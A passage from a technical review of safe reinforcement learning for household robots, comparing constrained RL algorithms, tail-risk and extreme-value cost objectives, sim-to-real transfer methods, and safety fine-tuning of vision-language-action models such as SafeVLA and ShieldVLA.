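| P3O | Raises a penalty while the cost exceeds the limit | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Keeps each policy update small while bounding expected cost | 83% | 6 |
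| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |

The basic Lagrangian method has the best safety record, partly because it can be overly conservative. At the hardest level of Point Goal, CRAX's version of the navigation task, it achieved a reward of 7.0 with a cost of 18.8. P3O achieved a reward of 56.0 with a cost of 23.5. Both costs were within the limit.

The percentages also don't measure how serious the failures are. PPOPID was unsafe on half the tasks at the middle level, but its costs on those tasks were only 25.2 to 26.5. Ordinary PPO reached a cost of 461 on one task, which the table counts as the same kind of failure.

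More steps allowed more repeated runs, which made the comparisons more reliable. When Tomilin and colleagues repeated each run with different random seeds, the uncertainty in the final score fell from about 90% of the average with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. Because each step took little compute, they could also try many settings. Limiting PPO to smaller policy changes in each update raised three algorithms' rewards on a block-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, while their costs stayed within one unit of the limit. With a slow simulator, they might have missed this setting and blamed the algorithms for the low rewards.

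Even with large numbers of steps, policies learned poorly from camera images. Tomilin and colleagues gave the policies 64-by-64-pixel images instead of direct measurements of the robot and its surroundings. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy, including PPO, which had no cost limit. On the other three, rewards fell and the policies had more trouble staying within the limit. Household robots depend on cameras, so CRAX's main results probably overestimate how well these algorithms would do in a kitchen.

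With the same total number of steps, training on easier levels first improved results on several of the hardest tasks but didn't help on Point Goal.

CRAX's hazards are common, and its costs depend on position, speed, height and contact. At the easiest level of Point Goal, PPO incurred a cost of about 100 per episode, so an algorithm learning to reduce that cost has plenty of examples. Results from CRAX are much weaker evidence about dangers that a robot meets once in thousands of episodes.

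### Why an average-cost limit overlooks rare hazards

An accident that happens in one episode out of 10,000 and has a cost of 1 adds only 0.0001 to the average episode cost. If it is the only source of cost, the designer has to set its cost at 250,000 before the average reaches a limit of 25:

0.0001 × 250,000 = 25

Such a large cost makes training erratic. With 2,000 copies and ten-step rollouts, each batch contains as many steps as 20 full episodes. An accident would therefore appear in about one batch in 500, or once per 500-update run on average. It would add 250,000 ÷ 20 = 12,500 to that batch's estimated episode cost. With the learning rate of 0.01 used earlier, λ would jump from 0 to about 125, even though the robot would have only one accident to learn from.

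The safety margin can't fix this. If a rollout can contain one such accident, the largest possible scaled cost, R, is 25 million. Even a batch with no accidents would then have a margin of about 108,000, so no policy could meet a limit of 25. Reducing the margin to 25 would take about 8.6 million copies.

A separate, tighter limit for the accident keeps minor violations from masking it, but the algorithm still needs enough accidents to determine whether the robot meets that limit. The designer can produce enough by placing the hazard in more episodes, as long as they correct for its higher frequency.

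### Limits on the worst episodes

A tail-risk objective is based on the worst outcomes instead of the average. The most common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, within a limit of 25, but its CVaR for the worst tenth of episodes is 100. The Lagrangian method treats this policy the same as one with a cost of exactly 10 in every episode, because λ depends only on the average.

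In tests of five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average cost across all episodes, which was enough to show that they were unsafe. On one task, CPO had an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also failed at the task, earning very little reward.

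Tetteh and Fleming then tried stronger methods, including a λ that responds to the worst recent episodes and a network that predicts the distribution of future costs. In navigation among many hazards, these methods drove the reward towards zero, and the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost above 130. In two running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst episodes within the limit without losing reward. Even an ordinary Lagrangian method could do this when it trained with a stricter limit.

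They suggest that this kind of control works when the robot can reliably produce episodes that are safe and rewarding. A pouring robot that can always move the power strip can probably do this, but a robot that has to reach through a crowded shelf of glasses may not be able to.

Assembling episodes from short rollouts makes the worst episodes harder to measure. Adding up group averages gives the average episode cost, but it can't show whether most of that cost would have come from one robot or been spread across all of them. In the arrangement with 2,000 copies, 20 robots finish an episode at each update, but 100 versions of the policy controlled each robot during that episode. Lim and Yoo suggest using the large batches to train networks that predict the whole distribution of costs, which might avoid this problem.

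Averaging only the worst tenth of episodes also does little for a hazard as rare as one episode in 10,000. If the accident is the only harm counted, this multiplies its weight by ten, from 0.0001 to 0.001. To give it full weight, the designer would have to average only the worst one in every 10,000 episodes, and the estimate would then depend on very few examples.

### Estimating rare losses from more common ones

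Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate rare large losses from more frequent moderate ones. Hydrologists use the same idea to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

chance that a loss above the threshold exceeds it by more than x = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

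Here σ sets the scale and ξ determines how quickly losses become less likely as they get larger. If σ is 10 and ξ is 0.5, a quarter of the losses above the threshold exceed it by more than 20, and 1% exceed it by more than 180. An algorithm can estimate both numbers from a few dozen moderate losses and use them to estimate how likely the largest losses are.

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a learning algorithm called EVAC. For each situation and action, a network learns the distribution of future losses. EVAC uses the network's estimates for the lower 96% of that distribution and a fitted Pareto curve for the rest. It chooses actions to reduce the average of the worst 5% of losses.

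In their experiments, entering a danger zone brought a penalty only some of the time. Two navigation tasks used Safety Gym, OpenAI's predecessor to Safety-Gymnasium. In one, a single large hazard lay between the robot and its goal, and each step inside it had a 5% chance of a penalty. The other had several smaller hazards near the goal and a 3% chance. A third task penalised a running robot, HalfCheetah, 5% of the time when it exceeded a speed limit. The table gives the share of steps that the trained robots spent in the danger zone or above the speed limit:

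| Task | Chance of a penalty per unsafe step | EVAC | Three other risk-averse algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large hazard | 5% | 0.0% | 11–18% |
| Several small hazards | 3% | 2.6% | 13–22% |
| HalfCheetah running | 5% | 2.9% | 17–41% |

EVAC earned slightly more reward than the other algorithms in both navigation tasks and nearly matched the best of them in the running task. In two other tasks with walking and hopping robots, it again had the fewest unsafe steps but earned less reward than any other algorithm.

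These penalties are much more common than one accident in 10,000 episodes. A robot that spends 50 steps in a hazard has a 92% chance of receiving at least one penalty if the chance per step is 5%, and a 78% chance if it is 3%. EVAC learns well from intermittent penalties, but the experiments don't show that it could learn about an accident that never occurred during training.

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same theory to cost limits. Its algorithm adds a margin for extreme costs to the average cost and requires the total to stay below the limit. It also replays the most extreme experiences more often during training. The paper reports significantly fewer violations than other methods, with competitive rewards. The margin remains large as long as some episodes are much worse than others, whereas Lim and Yoo's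 shrinks as the number of copies grows.

Extreme-value methods may suit slow simulators because they are designed to learn more from each loss. EVAC's navigation policies trained for only 70,000 steps, which OmniGibson could produce in about 49 minutes at 24 steps per second, although a household task seen through cameras would need many more steps. These methods also need losses that vary in size. If the cost is 1 when water reaches the power strip and 0 otherwise, there are no moderate losses from which to estimate the serious ones. A cost based on the distance between the water and the strip, like the near-miss measure described earlier, could provide them.

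## When simpler physics transfers better to real robots, and when it fails

Policies often do worse on a real robot than in simulation, and making the simulator's physics more accurate does not always narrow this sim-to-real gap. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph et al., 2022) found that policies for navigating buildings transferred better when the training simulator computed no forces than when it modeled physics more accurately. The real robot had a reliable built-in walking controller, so the policy did not have to learn to control its legs. Simplified physics works much less well for grasping and fitting parts together, where the policy usually has to handle contact itself.

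### Walking with and without simulated forces

Truong and colleagues trained policies to reach a point up to 30 metres away in an unfamiliar building. Once a second, the policy received a depth image and the position of the goal, and chose how fast the robot should move forwards, move sideways and turn. In kinematic training, the simulator moved the robot directly to the position those speeds would produce. In dynamic training, a walking controller turned the chosen speeds into joint torques 240 times a second, and a physics engine computed the forces and contacts.

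The experiment covered three four-legged robots (A1, AlienGo and Spot) and two simulators (Habitat and iGibson, OmniGibson's predecessor). Each policy was trained on eight GPUs for three days. In tests across 110 new scenes, kinematic policies did best for every robot, even in dynamic simulation, which they had not been trained in. For the A1 in iGibson, the success rate was 62.1% with kinematic training and 24.2% with dynamic training.

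These tests put the dynamic policies at a disadvantage because they used a better walking controller that was too slow for training, and the dynamic policies had been trained with a different one. An appendix repeats the tests with the controller from training. The kinematic policies still perform better, except for the A1 policy from iGibson, which had led by 38 points in the main test. The choice of controller can evidently matter as much as the choice of physics.

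Equal training time also gave the kinematic policies far more practice. In a separate comparison on the A1 in Habitat, Truong and colleagues instead trained both kinds of policy until they stopped improving. The kinematic policy took three days and about 500 million steps (roughly 1,900 per second), while the dynamic one took seven days and about 50 million (roughly 83 per second). The kinematic policy still succeeded 12 percentage points more often when tested under dynamic control.

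### Spot in an office lobby

Truong and colleagues then tested the policies on a real Boston Dynamics Spot in a furnished lobby that none of the policies had trained in. Spot's own software controlled the walking. Each row below covers 15 episodes, with three separately trained policies each running the same five routes. Path efficiency would be 100% if every run reached the goal by the shortest route. A near-collision means the robot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle. Spot's collision avoidance activated at 10 centimetres.

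| Training | Success | Path efficiency | Actions per episode | Near-collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, dynamic | 40% | 28.2% | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| iGibson, dynamic | 67% | 46.6% | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Habitat, kinematic | 100% | 82.7% | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| iGibson, kinematic | 100% | 83.2% | 33.1 | 4.5 |
| Habitat, kinematic, noise measured one direction at a time | 100% | 87.8% | 27.1 | 2.5 |
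| Habitat, kinematic, noise measured in all directions together | 100% | 88.8% | 22.7 | 2.8 |

The dynamic policies often got stuck beside furniture, where near-collisions add up quickly. The Habitat dynamic policy had 13 times as many near-collisions per episode as the kinematic one, but only about three times as many per action. Much of the difference therefore comes from poor navigation rather than riskier behavior.

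The last two rows show policies trained with some realism added back. Truong and colleagues commanded Spot to move at random speeds in an empty room and recorded how far its actual speed differed from the command. They fitted a normal distribution to 6,000 measurements and added random errors drawn from it during kinematic training. Path efficiency was 5 to 6 points higher than with the Habitat policy trained without noise. They suggest that uncertainty during training also taught the policy to take fewer risks. That is plausible, but a drop from 3.1 near-collisions to 2.5 or 2.8 over 15 episodes is too small to establish it.

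The perfect success rate comes from only fifteen trials, all in one lobby. At 95% confidence, fifteen straight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%.

### More practice or less overfitting?

Truong and colleagues give two reasons for the kinematic policies' success. Faster simulation gave them more experience, and the dynamic policies overfitted, learning to rely on details of the simulated physics that are wrong in reality. Their experiment can't fully separate these two effects. The clearest test would compare the policies after equal numbers of steps, but the main comparisons give them equal training time or train them until they stop improving. If the dynamic policy had stopped improving at 50 million steps, lack of practice alone wouldn't explain why it was worse.

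As evidence of overfitting, the researchers reported that policies trained with dynamic simulation in Habitat always had a lower success rate in iGibson's dynamic simulation. For the A1, the gap grew from 7.8 points after 12 million training steps to 27.2 after 50 million. For Spot, it rose from 14.0 to 21.6 and then fell to 15.6, and for AlienGo it stayed between 5 and 8. A widening gap doesn't prove overfitting, because a policy that rarely succeeds in Habitat can't do much worse in iGibson. Both simulators also use the Bullet physics engine, so some of the gap may come from differences other than the engine.

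One result from the lobby fits neither explanation well. The dynamic policy from iGibson succeeded in only 20% of episodes in a simulated copy of the lobby, but in about two-thirds of episodes on the real robot. A policy that depended on the simulator's quirks should have done worse on the real robot than in simulation.

The walking controller may explain more than either. The real Spot followed commands closely, with its forward speed typically differing from the command by about 5 centimetres per second at speeds of up to 50. The controller used in dynamic training followed commands poorly on some of the simulated robots. Truong and colleagues also note that its walking could become unstable at high speed, and that the dynamic policies learned to command low speeds, although the real Spot didn't need them to. Moving the robot straight to its commanded position may therefore have been the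 more accurate model of Spot, even though it left out the legs.

*Sim2Robot*, a thesis that includes related work on moving from kinematic training to dynamic control, argues that a simulator needs to model only what is necessary for generalisation. What is necessary can vary even within navigation. *Learning to Navigate Efficiently and Precisely in Real Environments* (2024) considers a robot that keeps moving while its neural network computes the next command. The robot is somewhere else by the time the command arrives, so the policy has to anticipate the robot's motion. The simulator updates a model of the robot and its controller 30 times a second, while the policy acts three times a second. This is more realistic than making the robot jump to each new position, but much simpler than computing the forces on every foot.

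### Simplified grasping in BEHAVIOR-1K

The skill-choosing policies that Li and colleagues trained in OmniGibson, which failed once grasping became fully physical, had relied on two simplifications. If a destination was reachable, the simulator placed the robot there without simulating the journey. If all the gripper's fingers touched an object, the simulator attached it rigidly to the gripper, so it couldn't slip. Li and colleagues removed them one after the other during testing:

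| Grasping | Movement | Storing decorations | Collecting rubbish | Wiping a table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | Jump to destination | 48% | 42% | 77% |
| Simplified | Full motion | 46% | 36% | 73% |
| Physical | Full motion | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Skipping the journey did little harm, which agrees with the navigation results, but attaching objects to the gripper left out the hardest part of the task. The zeros don't show that the policies chose the wrong skills, since a correct decision to pick up a bottle still fails if the bottle slips. They also don't show that training with physical grasping would have solved the problem. Li and colleagues describe physically grasping arbitrary objects as an open research problem.

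Researchers scanned a mock apartment, recreated it in the OmniGibson simulator and tested the rubbish-collecting task on a real two-armed robot called Tiago. The learned policy succeeded in about 40% of 50 simulated runs and none of 26 real ones. When a person chose the skills instead, the real robot succeeded in about 22% of 27 runs. Grasping errors caused around 40% of the real failures in both cases. For the learned policy, another 44% came from choosing the wrong skill, because the camera's images differed from the simulated ones in contrast, wood texture and reflections.

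Small errors also built up on the real robot. Tiago sometimes stopped slightly out of place, which made the next grasp harder, while the simulated robot always had its exact position. A household robot trained under these assumptions might correctly choose to move a power strip but knock over the glass beside it.

### Randomising the simulator

Designers who can't make a simulator accurate can make it varied. Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings from episode to episode, so that the policy can't depend on any one of them. The policy π maximises

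E over ξ [ J(π, ξ) ]

where ξ is a randomly drawn set of properties, such as the friction of a counter and the weight of a jug, and J is the policy's average reward in a simulator with those properties. The aim is for reality to fall somewhere within the range.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues applied this idea to physics by training a robot arm to push an object to a target while varying the simulated dynamics. The policy was trained only in simulation but performed about as well on a real robot. Fast simulators suit this method because each copy of a scene can have different properties. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) trained a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in 4,096 randomised copies on a single RTX 3090.

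Training across a wide range of simulated conditions can make a robot overly cautious. If the counter might be anything from dry to icy, the policy that does best on average may treat every counter as slippery. Some methods increase this effect on purpose by training on the worst fraction of simulated conditions, just as tail-risk objectives train on the worst fraction of episodes. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) considers this worthwhile when the real conditions are unknown and failure would have serious consequences, but wasteful otherwise.

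A robot can avoid some of this by working out the conditions as it moves. In rapid motor adaptation, a network estimates properties such as load and friction from the robot's recent movements, and the policy adjusts within a fraction of a second. This is closer to real caution, but it isn't always enough. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a four-legged robot using this method kept its balance under a 15-kilogram load. But it adopted a conservative posture, followed commands less accurately and used more power than with a policy adapted in a learned model of its dynamics.

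Randomisation also can't correct an error in the form of the physics, because changing the friction coefficient doesn't change how the engine calculates contact. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter for a humanoid robot copying human movements. A policy trained in Isaac Sim succeeded 95.7% of the time there, but only 14.3% of the time in Isaac Gym and 3.6% in MuJoCo. This is much stronger evidence of overfitting to a simulator than the Habitat and iGibson comparison, since the policy started with a high success rate and the engines differed more.

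Lei and colleagues' remedy was to train in Isaac Sim, Isaac Gym and Genesis at once, which raised success in MuJoCo to 56.4%. Most of that improvement disappears in comparison with the best single simulator, because a policy trained in Isaac Gym alone reached 50.0%. Training in all three took 5.0 seconds per update, compared with 2.1 for Isaac Gym. Their proof that a mixture is better assumes that reality is closer to some blend of the simulators than to any one of them. They also ran their policies successfully on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, but they give no real-world success rates to show how much the mixture helped.

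### Modelling the motors

Sometimes one part of the robot, such as the motors, causes most of the gap between simulation and reality. Simulators often assume that a motor immediately delivers whatever torque the controller commands. Real motors respond late, have limited torque, and lose some of it to friction in their gears.

*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) replaced this assumption with a small neural network trained on measurements from the real robot. The network predicts each joint's torque from the joint's recent speeds and the recent differences between its commanded and actual positions. It has three hidden layers of 32 units and computes the torques for all 12 joints in about 12 microseconds, roughly a two-thousandth of the time that OmniGibson's fluid and cloth took per step in its smaller test scene. He and Xu report that policies trained with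 the network worked on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, without further training, and could get it back on its feet after a fall.

Several later projects found that randomisation wasn't enough without a better motor model. In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot trained with common randomisation settings often failed to walk properly. After the researchers added a motor network, it walked normally on flat ground. They suspect the network may fit only the robot they measured, so a manufacturer might have to repeat the measurements for each machine.

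In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) matched a simulated motor to a real one without torque sensors. They gave both motors the same commands, compared their movements and adjusted the simulated motor until the movements matched. They then trained one walking policy with the improved motor model and another with the default. Over ten real runs, the robot walked 46% farther on average and turned off course 75% less when using the policy trained with the improved model.

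That result shows physical fidelity helping a real robot to walk, which appears to conflict with Truong and colleagues' result. The results differ because Kovalev and colleagues' policy controlled the legs directly, so errors in the simulated motors affected everything it learned, while Spot's policy only chose a speed and direction. A motor model also adds little computation, so a designer can use one and still run thousands of copies of the simulation.

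### Contact, touch and soft materials

Contact errors are harder to correct because even a small one can change the outcome completely. A peg that is half a millimetre off may jam instead of sliding into its hole. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) argues that randomisation often trades accuracy for robustness in these cases and fails to capture the abrupt changes. The paper instead trains a model of the motion in simulation, then refines it with real trajectories and touch readings, including failed attempts.

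*ConCent* (2026) starts from one real demonstration of picking up a part and inserting it. It matches the simulated contact to the demonstration, then restricts reinforcement learning to behaviour consistent with that contact. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which could exploit anything the simulator allowed, didn't transfer reliably on the insertion task. The restricted policy did better, even though other parts of the simulated physics were still wrong.

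Designers can also withhold information that the simulator gets wrong. *Beyond Binary* (2026) reduces the readings from a robot hand's touch sensors to the strength and location of the contact force, because these match between simulation and reality. It leaves out the sideways component (shear) because the simulated values were unreliable. This helps the policy transfer, but it also removes a useful early warning that an object the robot is carrying, such as a full glass, is starting to slip.

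A compliant controller, which gives way when it meets resistance, can handle some of the contact on the real robot instead. In *TDC* (2026), the policy predicts which direction the robot should press, and an engineer sets how hard. As with Spot, the simulator can leave out whatever a dependable controller handles later.

Pushing an object across a table lies between navigation and insertion. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025), Wei, Agarwal and colleagues trained policies on a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. The simulated ones came from a planner that ignored momentum, so an object stopped as soon as the robot stopped pushing it. With 50 real demonstrations alone, the robot succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts. Adding simulated data, despite its crude physics, raised this to 19 with the best mixture.

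Wei and colleagues replaced the real robot with a second, more detailed simulator to find out which inaccuracies mattered. Matching the training data's physics to this simulator's raised success by 15.5%. Matching the images perfectly reduced success slightly, apparently because the policy could no longer use them to distinguish the two sets of physics. Performance recovered when the researchers labelled each example with its source.

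Researchers have also studied soft materials, though some of the evidence is about the simulator more than the policy. *PhyVisGen* (2026) compares the outline of a simulated soft gripper with camera images of the real one and reports a close match. *SimEX* (2026) uses a coding agent to improve robot programs through simulated experiments, and its tasks include towel folding. Its controlled tests use a second simulator in place of a real robot, so they show whether a method works under different physics, but not whether either simulator's cloth behaves like a real towel.

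He and Xu expect randomisation to work less well for touch than for vision, but note that nobody has tested this in a controlled study. In a corresponding experiment for water, researchers would train one pouring policy with thirteen spheres and another with thousands of particles, then compare how much each spills on a real counter.

### Ten thousand trials with wrong gravity and poor images

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, did vary both physics and image quality and test the results on real robots, in a study with more than 10,000 real trials. They trained a VLA model on 100 simulated demonstrations per task. In one version, they reduced gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 metres per second squared and friction from 0.5 to 0.001, and made objects slightly bouncy. In another, they kept the normal physics but turned off ray tracing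 and used the lowest image quality. Adding up their trial counts gives these real-world success rates:

| Task | Normal physics, best images | Extreme physics, best images | Normal physics, poorest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 49.6% | 40.4% | 13.1% |
| Placing a cup | 41.0% | 36.2% | 14.6% |
| Hitting a block with a hammer | 11.5% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Stacking two bowls | 63.1% | 59.2% | 41.9% |
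| Picking up two bottles | 23.8% | 11.9% | 6.2% |
| All trials | 38.3% | 31.1% | 15.1% |

A robot can learn to stack bowls almost as well from a simulation with hardly any gravity as from one with normal gravity. The policies learned by imitation, so they mainly had to reproduce arm movements, and the right movement for placing a bowl depends largely on where the objects are. A policy that learned by trial and error would have more opportunity to exploit false physics. Performance dropped most on hammering and lifting bottles, which both depend on a firm grip.

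Poor images hurt performance more than extreme physics on every task. Wei and colleagues found physics more important, but their policies had also seen demonstrations from the test environment, whereas Jin and colleagues' policies had no real images to learn from. Pushing also depends on friction throughout the movement.

Simple variation in geometry also helped a great deal. Without randomisation, the robot pressed the bell in 2.7% of real trials. Varying only the table height, by up to three centimetres, raised this to 36.9%, while varying only the lighting raised it to 12.3%. In a separate experiment, additional reinforcement learning in simulation increased the average real-world success rate across the five tasks from 5.6% to 33.4%, and adding randomisation raised it to 42.8%. A fast simulator with fairly ordinary physics can support all of this, provided it renders good images.

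A policy can succeed in simulation and still fail at the real task because of an error in the simulator. *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026) examined how the visual features a policy uses change as the robot moves. As the researchers increased the mismatch between these changes in simulation and in reality, real success fell from 100 of 100 attempts to 2 of 100. Success in the simulator stayed nearly perfect, and a standard measure of image realism didn't explain the fall. A robot trained to stop pouring when the water nears the rim could have the same problem if the simulated surface rises at the wrong rate, even if each image looks realistic.

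### What real-robot tests have measured

These experiments measured distance walked, tasks completed and near-collisions. None measured a rare household hazard, such as water reaching a live power strip, or compared how often policies trained in fast simulators and those trained in more detailed ones cause such a hazard. The near-collisions in the lobby are the most similar event measured, but they happened several times per episode.

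Ordinary real-world trials are too slow for this purpose. To show with 95% confidence that an accident happens less than once in 10,000 episodes, a tester would need about 30,000 accident-free episodes, roughly three times as many trials as Jin and colleagues ran. Staging the hazard requires far fewer episodes. A tester could put an unplugged power strip beside the glass and have the robot pour 300 times. If the strip stayed dry every time, the chance of wetting it in such a scene would be below about 1%. If one pour in 10,000 at home happens beside a strip, the overall risk would be below one in a million, as long as the staged counters resemble the real ones.

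## Simulators used for safety training of vision-language-action models

A VLA model learns little about accidents from demonstrations, but researchers can fine-tune it afterwards with reinforcement learning that penalizes harm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe *SafeVLA* as the first systematic attempt to build safety constraints into VLA models this way. They penalize collisions and disturbed objects, and later projects have mostly done the same.

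### Training in AI2-THOR houses

SafeVLA uses the household simulator AI2-THOR, with 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 object models. Zhang and colleagues used it to build a set of tasks called Safety-CHORES. In ObjNav, the robot searches several rooms for a named object. In PickUp, it starts in front of a surface and picks up an object. Fetch combines the two. An episode lasts at most 600 steps, and the tests use houses the robot never saw in training.

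At each step, the policy receives an instruction and images from two cameras, one facing the direction of travel and one facing the arm. It then chooses one of 20 actions:

- Six move the base 20 centimetres forwards or backwards, or turn it 6 or 30 degrees either way.
- Eight move the arm 2 or 10 centimetres in, out, up or down.
- Two rotate the gripper by 10 degrees.
- Four pick up an object, lower it, declare a subtask complete or end the episode.

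Picking up an object is a single action, so the policy can't learn how firmly to grip a glass.

The starting policy, SPOC, had learned from simulated expert demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues class it as a VLA model, but it is a small transformer, whereas a model like OpenVLA has billions of parameters. They fine-tuned it on eight H100 GPUs, each running four copies of the environment, for 15 million steps on ObjNav and PickUp and 25 million on Fetch. The Lagrangian method adjusted the penalty for unsafe behaviour. They set the cost limit at 20% of the final cost of FLaRe, an earlier method that trains only for task success, or about 2.3 per episode for ObjNav.

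### How the program detects five hazards

| Hazard | What triggers a cost |
|---|---|
| Corner | The robot collides where few nearby points on the map are reachable |
| Blind spot | The robot collides with an object that it saw recently but can't see now |
| Fragile collection | The robot touches and disturbs an object in a dense cluster of movable objects |
| Critical point | The robot's action shifts an object that a slight push would dislodge |
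| Dangerous equipment | The robot touches and disturbs an object on a list of dangerous items, such as a handsaw |

Each violation adds a cost of 1. If a hazard depends on a sequence of events, the program adds the cost at the last step of the sequence. An episode's total cost is the sum over all five hazards.

The critical-point check uses the physics engine to find precarious objects, so the designer doesn't have to list them beforehand. It gives every object a small push in a random direction, runs the physics for a few frames, records which objects moved too far, and puts everything back. A knife balanced on the edge of a table, for example, would fail this test.

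Other checks are cruder than their names suggest. The pseudocode for fragile collections checks how closely objects are packed but not what they are made of, so it could flag a pile of cushions and would miss a lone wine glass. The check for dangerous equipment doesn't test whether a stove is on, so it doesn't train the robot to treat a lit burner differently from a cold one.

### SafeVLA's results

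The table gives success rates and average costs per episode:

| Policy | ObjNav | PickUp | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, before fine-tuning | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty for harm | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

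Zhang and colleagues report 83.58% fewer safety violations than FLaRe in total across the three tasks, with reductions of 81% to 95% on individual tasks. Average success also rose from 78% to 81%. The robot still commits about eight violations each time it tries to fetch something.

A breakdown by hazard shows where the improvement came from:

| Hazard | SPOC | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
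| Corner | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile collection | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 |

Corners and blind spots make up more than 90% of every policy's safety cost. Although Zhang and colleagues describe a consistent improvement across all five hazards, SafeVLA touched dangerous equipment about three times as often as FLaRe did. The totals resemble those for ObjNav, which has 200 test episodes, so the figures probably represent 13 contacts for SafeVLA and 4 for FLaRe. These are too few contacts to conclude that SafeVLA is worse, but they don't show an improvement. Training applied one limit to the total cost, so a hazard that added only 0.02 to the average had almost no influence on training.

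Placing hazards in the training scenes seems to improve both safety and task success considerably. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in single rooms without the deliberately added hazards, its safety cost on ObjNav rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. The simpler rooms also offered less variety, which may explain part of the difference.

On tasks that the robot had almost no chance of completing, FLaRe's average cost was 71.7 and SafeVLA's was 2.2. The robot trained with SafeVLA explored for a while and then often stopped moving, which is sensible when the object can't be found but would be too cautious on a task it could complete.

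To test whether the safety training generalised to new hazards, the SafeVLA paper added five categories proposed by GPT-4, including electrical appliances and fallen objects. SafeVLA's total penalty for these was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. This is weak evidence of generalisation, because the original five checks already caught at least 95% of the violations in each new category, so the robot had trained on penalties for nearly all of these events.

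Zhang and colleagues also ran the pick-up policy on a real two-armed robot, where it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation. They show videos but give no success or collision rates.

### ShieldVLA and the last chance to recover

A car one metre from a wall hasn't hit anything, but if it is going too fast to stop or turn, the collision is already unavoidable. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, train a network to recognise such situations. It estimates

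V(s) = max over policies of [ min over time of γᵗ ℓ(sₜ) ]

where ℓ is a safety margin, positive when the robot is safe and negative during a violation. V is the worst discounted margin the robot would reach if it behaved as safely as possible from now on. A negative value means that no safe recovery remains.

The network learns from recorded steps by moving its estimate towards

(1 − γ) × present margin + γ × the smaller of the present margin and the next step's estimate

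If the present margin is 0.5, the next estimate is −0.2 and γ is 0.99, the target is 0.005 − 0.198, or about −0.19. The network therefore learns to treat the present situation as unsafe even though the robot hasn't touched anything.

If the estimate is above a threshold, the policy learns only from the task reward; otherwise, it learns only to make its situation safer. The Lagrangian method instead weighs reward against cost in every state. ShieldVLA's safety network also reuses stored experience, so one rare collision can contribute to many updates.

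The safety margins come from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight vision-language model. It rates each camera image on separate questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. A simple formula combines the ratings and calibrates them against one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. The trained robot doesn't need the rating model.

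Tayal and Nambi compared the two methods on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Simulator | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL, steering a car around obstacles | Their own simple car model | 22%, cost 2.66 | 32%, cost 1.30 |
| TurtleBot-Nav, driving to a coloured ball | MuJoCo | 34%, cost 14.6 | 54%, cost 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | AI2-THOR | 59%, cost 1.82 | 68%, cost 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | AI2-THOR | 34%, cost 8.98 | 49%, cost 5.50 |
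| Franka-Reach, moving an arm past a cylinder | MuJoCo | 34%, cost 13.4 | 45%, cost 3.50 |

The ShieldVLA paper defines success as reaching the goal without a single violation, which helps explain why SafeVLA's navigation success is much lower there than in its own paper. ShieldVLA raised success by an average of 13 percentage points. The paper also reports a 57% average reduction in cost, but the figures in its table average about 47%. The average would be 57% if ShieldVLA's cost on Dubins-VL were zero, as the paper's text states, rather than the 1.30 in the table.

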